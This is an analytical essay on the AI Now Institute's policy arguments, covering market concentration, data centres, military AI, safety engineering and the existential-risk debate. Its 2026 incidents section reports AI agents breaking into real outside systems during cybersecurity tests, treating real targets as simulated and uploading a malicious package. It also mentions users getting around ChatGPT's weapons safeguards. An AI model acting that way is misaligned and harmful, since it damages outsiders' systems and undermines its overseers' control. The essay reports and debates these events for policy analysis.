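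The two reports share a diagnosis, but the second relies less on the federal government. In 2023 Khan ran the FTC, and Kak and Myers West thought regulators were "primed for action". By June 2025 President Trump had removed the FTC's Democratic commissioners and was promoting data centres as national policy. The federal government now looked more like the industry's partner than a check on it, so *Artificial Power* gives organisers and the states a larger role. Its economic argument also focuses less on monopoly profits and more on debt, subsidy and the risk of a bailout.

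### Does the argument hold up?

Some of the best counterarguments come from replies to the FTC's cloud inquiry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023) cited a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that large cloud providers have much lower costs than companies running their own systems. NetChoice (2023), another trade association, argued that cloud services are only part of a wider market for information technology. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) called competition among providers "intense" and said they also compete with their customers' own IT departments. Amazon and Google belong to both trade associations, which is a reason to check the claims but not to dismiss them.

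The point about cost is right and fits AI Now's account, since the scale that makes computing cheap also makes it hard for a newcomer to match the price. The point about in-house systems holds for a company that stores payroll records, but not for one that wants to train a leading model. In 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that competition was not working well.

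On innovation, the technology think tank ITIF defended data collection in *FTC Report Built on False Assumptions and Unsubstantiated Claims* (2024), a reply to a different FTC report. It argued that data makes tailored services and efficiency possible. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found evidence that privacy rules can backfire. Just after Europe's privacy law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Kak and Myers West anticipated this danger, so they wanted policymakers to develop privacy and competition policy together.

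Events since 2023 have most weakened the claim about data. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without Google's or Meta's store of personal data, and Chinese developers have done the same or come close. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind the best public closed models. Customers who dislike the leading companies' terms therefore have a real alternative. However, American agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on the outputs of the leading companies' models, so the small gap may depend partly on those companies' work.

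The claim about computing power has held up much better. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the big cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' services. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895bn in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total is roughly 13 times its current annualized revenue, and few newcomers could sign such contracts.

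Yet Anthropic sold shares to the public that month at a valuation above a trillion dollars, so at least one dependent AI company is now worth more than most of the companies such firms depend on. The same figures fit the argument of *Artificial Power* fairly well, since a company that owes its suppliers so much could do wide damage if it failed, but they don't show that taxpayers will have to rescue it.

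### Taking the argument to Congress

In May 2024 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy after nine private "insight forums". Kak and Myers West called the forums a "stalling tactic". They wanted enforceable rules that made companies show that their products were safe before releasing them, and feared that $32bn in proposed research money would go back to the owners of computing infrastructure. That Congress passed no comprehensive AI law.

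A year later the institute was defending laws that states had already passed. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and according to the institute, Kak testified against the ban to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 21 May 2025. The House passed the bill with the ban the next morning, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and several Republican senators had also opposed the ban, so Kak's testimony was a small part of a broad campaign. In December, President Trump revived the idea with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

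Wells testified in the House on 11 June 2026, seven weeks after AI Now published *Uber for Nursing Part II*. She wrote the first part with Funda Ustek Spilda for the Roosevelt Institute in 2024, drawing on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants who find shifts through apps. On some apps they bid against each other, and the lowest hourly rate can win. They may pay fees, arrive at a hospital they don't know and lose access to work if their rating falls. Most apps treat them as independent contractors, without the protection employees have.

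Some nurses choose the apps for the flexibility. The 29 interviews show how software can set the terms of a job without an identifiable manager, but they can't establish how common the problems are. Myers West's Senate testimony followed on 16 June, and neither hearing is known to have changed a law.

### Data centres and the 2026 elections

The AI Now Institute has probably found its most promising openings outside Washington. Its *Research* page lists a *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published on 1 April 2026, whose subtitle describes state and local measures "to Stop Rampant AI Data Center Expansion". Towns can refuse building permits even if they can't regulate AI models, which gives residents some power over companies that Congress has largely left alone.

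It is less clear that fewer data centres would reduce the concentration of power. If computing capacity becomes scarcer, the companies that already own it can charge more, and new competitors have nowhere to build data centres of their own. A moratorium may still be right for a different reason, if a town is worried about its water or electricity bills.

On 19 October AI Now held the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a progressive media and advocacy group. More Perfect Union's events arm paid for it, according to the two groups' *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*. The speakers included Khan, Karen Hao of AI Now's board, and the writers Arundhati Roy and Naomi Klein. The main political result was that the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's data centre moratorium, according to a Gizmodo report in the AI Now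 Institute's *Press* archive. He may already have been receptive to the idea, since AI Now's former policy director, Rashida Richardson, already worked in his office.

After the November midterms, the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (13 November 2026) urged Congress not to side with Silicon Valley. It called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and objected that the bill would override state, local and tribal powers. It also argued that the bill would speed up data centre construction in return for "token" protection for electricity customers.

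The statement added that voters had just rejected "the AI buildout". Candidates who favoured moratoria did win, but people vote on many issues, so those wins do not by themselves show that voters rejected data centres. It is too early to tell whether the statement has changed any votes in Congress.

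## Safety engineering, military AI and the dispute over existential risk

*Confronting Tech Power* called on companies to prove their products safe before release. AI Now's fullest account of what counts as proof comes from Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, who applies safety methods used for nuclear plants and aircraft to AI. Her work also provides the technical arguments in the institute's case against centring AI policy on existential risk.

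### How a safety engineer judges an AI system

While working at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) adapted the method to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Suppose an army wants a language model to translate intercepted phone calls. An engineer would first write down the operating conditions: which dialects, how much background noise, who reads the output and what they may do with it. Khlaaf calls this description the "operational design domain", a term borrowed from self-driving cars.

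The engineer then lists the hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, such as a mistranslation that makes a shopkeeper look like a fighter. Each hazard gets ratings for severity and likelihood, which together give the risk. Someone with public authority decides how much risk is tolerable. The developer must then present a safety case, an argument that uses tests and other evidence to show that the system stays within that limit under those conditions.

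Khlaaf separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. A product can do exactly what its maker wants and still hurt others. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane for a turn, but it could do so every time and still cause crashes. It also needs a safety requirement, such as not crossing a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

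The distinction is useful, but it doesn't put alignment outside safety, as Khlaaf suggests it does. A system that pursues a goal nobody intended can also hurt bystanders, and her own definition of safety covers harm from a failed attempt to carry out the intent.

Frontier safety evaluates the model rather than a specific use of it. Anthropic or Google DeepMind might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold the company set itself. Khlaaf objects that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to establish that it is safe in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general.

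That argument is strong for targeting software but weaker for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because the maker can't list everything users will do with it, and testing what the model could help them do is one way to find hazards. The two approaches can also be combined, as Khlaaf and OpenAI researchers did in a 2022 hazard analysis for models that write code.

### Foundation models in surveillance and targeting

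In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that American policy was guarding against the wrong military uses of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The main worry was that such models might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Almost no model crossed the general threshold at the time. Armed forces were adopting smaller systems for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, which the reporting rule did not cover.

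The argument has three premises. First, commercial foundation models learn from personal information, which is also what an army needs to identify and follow people. Second, nobody can reliably remove that information or stop outsiders from extracting it, even when the developer keeps the model's parameters secret. Third, a military buyer can't trace all the data and human labour that went into a commercial model, so an adversary may have tampered with it.

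Much of the evidence comes from security research and companies' sales pitches. Microsoft proposed OpenAI's image generator as a way to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. In simulations, off-the-shelf models often escalated conflicts. In Gaza, the Israeli army used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to choose and locate targets. All three relied on personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that they facilitated a large civilian death toll.

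The paper acknowledges that none of the three is a foundation model. They show what an army may do with error-prone predictions about people, but not that personal data inside a commercial chatbot has put anyone on a target list. Better evidence came in February 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Israel's military was using American commercial models in its war, including to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

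Khlaaf and her co-authors concluded that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models. They wanted policymakers to treat personal data in training sets as a security risk, require traceability for military AI, and make limits on selling citizens' data also cover models trained on it. They warned that governments could use such models to obtain information that would otherwise require a warrant. They added that a model built only for the military could still make mistakes and leak its training data.

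The case for traceability is convincing. Removing personal data would be much harder, because names and life stories appear across most of the public web. *Mind the Gap* was also too quick to call the weapons risk hypothetical. In October 2025 NBC News reported that users could get around ChatGPT's safeguards and obtain weapons instructions. In a comment excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Myers West responded that this showed the need for "robust pre-deployment testing", which frontier safety researchers also want.

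### Risk thresholds since the nuclear age

After *Mind the Gap*, which dealt with what governments were overlooking, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) addressed who decides how much danger is acceptable. It began with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, about the level of risk people accept in daily life, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million.

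In Starr's view, experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide how much of it the public will bear. Modern standards turn such decisions into engineering targets. For instance, a protective system at "safety integrity level" 3 may fail once in every 1,000 to 10,000 times it is needed.

AI has no agreed thresholds of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own, citing a race with China and speculative existential risks. They accuse both of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the trusted terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already set. Anthropic's policy referred to showing that a model would not cause a "large-scale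 catastrophe", but it gave no number and did not define catastrophe.

The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, created to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, also chose to assess general capabilities. Its work ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that armed forces should keep their existing standards and that public bodies should set thresholds for AI. Otherwise, they argue, lower military standards may spread to policing, energy and other civilian systems.

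The criticism of the vocabulary is well founded, since a general who reads "safety case" may assume much more testing than was done. It is less clear that fear of extinction helped weaken military standards. Armed forces had their own reasons to want AI quickly, and many people who fear extinction oppose an arms race. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West think abstract talk of alignment made safety easier to dismiss, but Vance may just have disliked regulation.

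The nuclear precedent also weakens part of their argument. In 1975 a US government study worked through chains of possible failures to estimate the odds of reactor accidents far worse than any that had happened. So safety engineering can cover hazards that have never occurred.

### Nuclear licences and the kill chain

AI Now published *Fission for Algorithms*, a report on nuclear power, on 11 November 2025. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and in May of that year President Trump had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. In the report's subtitle, AI Now calls the result "The Undermining of Nuclear Regulation in Service of AI".

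Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, AI Now's senior advisor on safety and security, both support nuclear energy. According to a news report excerpted by the AI Now Institute, they worry about the combination of faster licensing, pressure to build for AI, and the growing use of language models in the work. Guerra said nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through long licensing reviews and by learning from what goes wrong. Delaying a reactor can also do harm by keeping coal plants running, and their pollution kills people every year. A shorter deadline is tolerable if the regulator can still refuse a weak application, but dangerous if officials must approve whatever they have not finished checking.

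The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) explains military AI to a general audience. Airwars is a non-profit that tracks civilian casualties, and a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. Khlaaf and Myers West had argued that errors build up along this chain when one AI system feeds another. If four systems in a row are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. Human reviewers can catch some mistakes, but only if they have the time and information to disagree.

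*Double Agents*, a July 2026 report, argues that AI agents used for cyber defence can themselves add to cyber risk.

### Four objections to the extinction argument

AI Now's people have made several different arguments against concentrating on existential risk, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times in June 2016, before the institute existed. She called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, such as discrimination in policing and hiring. Kak and Myers West made a similar argument in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, published in The Atlantic in November 2023, just after Britain's summit on AI safety. They contrasted company executives' warnings of extinction with the wrongful denial of health cover and the military's use of AI in Gaza.

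Whittaker told Fast Company in May 2023 that she saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Most people who fear a loss of control don't base that fear on consciousness, since software doesn't need feelings to pursue a harmful goal. Her point about unplugging is more relevant to their concern, but it holds only if operators would notice the trouble in time and still control the machines involved.

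She also doubted the companies' motives. In a Guardian interview that June, she said the executives signing warnings were among the few people who could pause AI. A company that presents itself as a guardian against future catastrophe can gain a role in writing government rules. Khlaaf and Myers West developed this argument in 2025 by criticizing thresholds set by the industry.

Khlaaf has also argued that talk of extreme danger makes AI products seem more powerful than they are. In October 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, she called Anthropic's safeguard to stop its model, Claude, from helping people build nuclear weapons a magic trick and "security theater". She reasoned that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter to stop it from revealing them proves little. She is right about secrets, but a model might still combine public information in ways that help a weapons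 programme.

These arguments lead to different conclusions when governments lose interest in safety. The AI Now Institute lists a statement by Kak and Myers West on the Paris AI summit, dated 10 February 2025, and another, dated 14 February, on Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. The new name moved away from the broad "AI safety" that AI Now had criticised, but the change brought the British body no closer to safety engineering. In April, Khlaaf and Myers West objected that the British body still evaluated general capabilities. They also warned that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would cause more failures, because the two are closely linked.

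### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the argument shifted from hypothetical behavior by AI agents to actual incidents. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported on the alarm among researchers after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

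Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two failures. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

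According to the AI Now Institute, its senior research scientist, Boyan Milanov, blamed the companies, telling the New York Times in October that they had failed to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. The misconfiguration supports his claim. But better isolation would have kept the models away from other people's computers without changing how they treated evidence that the targets were real. A safety engineer would record both the poor isolation and the models' treatment of that evidence as hazards.

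Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September over what he saw as the industry's recklessness. He warned of systems that could "acquire real power and resources" (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). Within a week Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said he had also left his company and that AI "has the potential to kill us all".

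Two of the best-known researchers in the field agreed with the warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on the problem, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's warning deserves particular weight because he had long expected AI to advance gradually and developers to make it safe.

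Their case rests on several developments rather than any single incident. AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real companies' systems, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had stood open for decades. Developers are racing to build more capable models before they can reliably control the ones they have. If control failed badly enough, nobody would have a chance to correct it, so waiting for an accident record like aviation's would mean acting too late.

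Whether the risk of extinction exceeds Starr's upper limit depends largely on whether such estimates deserve any trust. Spread over thirty years, a 10% chance of extinction would give each person about a one-in-285 chance of dying that way in any year, which is 35 times the limit. A 0.3% chance over the same period would be enough to reach it. So by the institute's own preferred standard, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still have reason to call the risk intolerable.

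Khlaaf replies that an expert's hunch is not a risk assessment. According to the AI Now Institute, in a WIRED article of 10 November she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. She is right that Hinton's figure is a judgement, not the result of a model anyone can check. But the incidents provide some of the information such a model needs, namely a hazard, a cause and a record of safeguards that failed.

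### What the new evidence changes

The incidents most weaken the argument that there is no evidence. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West wrote of the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to foundation models. A year later, models had acted against outsiders in ways their developers had not intended. These incidents do not show that extinction is likely, but they are documented cases of small-scale loss of control.

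The claim that companies exaggerate what their products can do has also become less convincing. Both military papers state that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with AI proofs of long-open conjectures. The narrower point about reliability still holds, because a computer can often check a proof, but nobody can check a target list that way before a strike. Khlaaf's remark to Gizmodo in October 2025 that "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions" still matters when the prediction concerns a person's life.

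Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms depends on how legislators respond to them. Biden's order, which *Mind the Gap* criticised for its thresholds, also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Fight for the Future called for regulation to hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. The group has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare, so it is hard to accuse it of neglecting present harms. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, likewise treated fear of the technology as a reason to regulate aggressively.

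Kate Brennan, AI Now's senior director, still tried to steer a New York Times round table in October away from abstract risk and towards harm that companies are causing now. Her concern is reasonable because time and political attention are limited, but a rule that makes developers test and document their systems can address both.

The suspicion about companies' influence has held up best. In November, Brennan described an essay by OpenAI's head of global affairs as the work of "a private company that is trying to advocate for policies for its own benefit". This doesn't discredit Coxon or Chughtai, who had left their employers and criticised the industry, and a claim that benefits a company can still be true.

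The New York City Council took testimony from AI Now's Aashna Agarwal in October, and on the 5th it heard former insiders and company representatives. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Coxon testified that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

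Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. This resembles a safety case, but it does not include a tolerable level of risk set by someone other than the developer, which Khlaaf insists on.

There is much less practical disagreement about who should be in charge. Coxon and Fight for the Future want outside regulation, as AI Now does, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also said that their most advanced products need it. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a good example of why AI Now distrusts voluntary promises. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Myers West summarised the original pledge as saying that if the company believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, it "would stop building them". Anthropic later loosened the policy, and no regulator could hold it to the earlier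 version.

The federal agreement of late September 2026 also consists of voluntary steps and largely lets companies police themselves, according to ABC News. New York's council was considering stronger measures, including mandatory disclosure, rewards for whistleblowers and third-party approval of AI systems used in the city. Third-party approval comes close to what Khlaaf has in mind, if the council, not the companies, decides how much risk an approver may accept.
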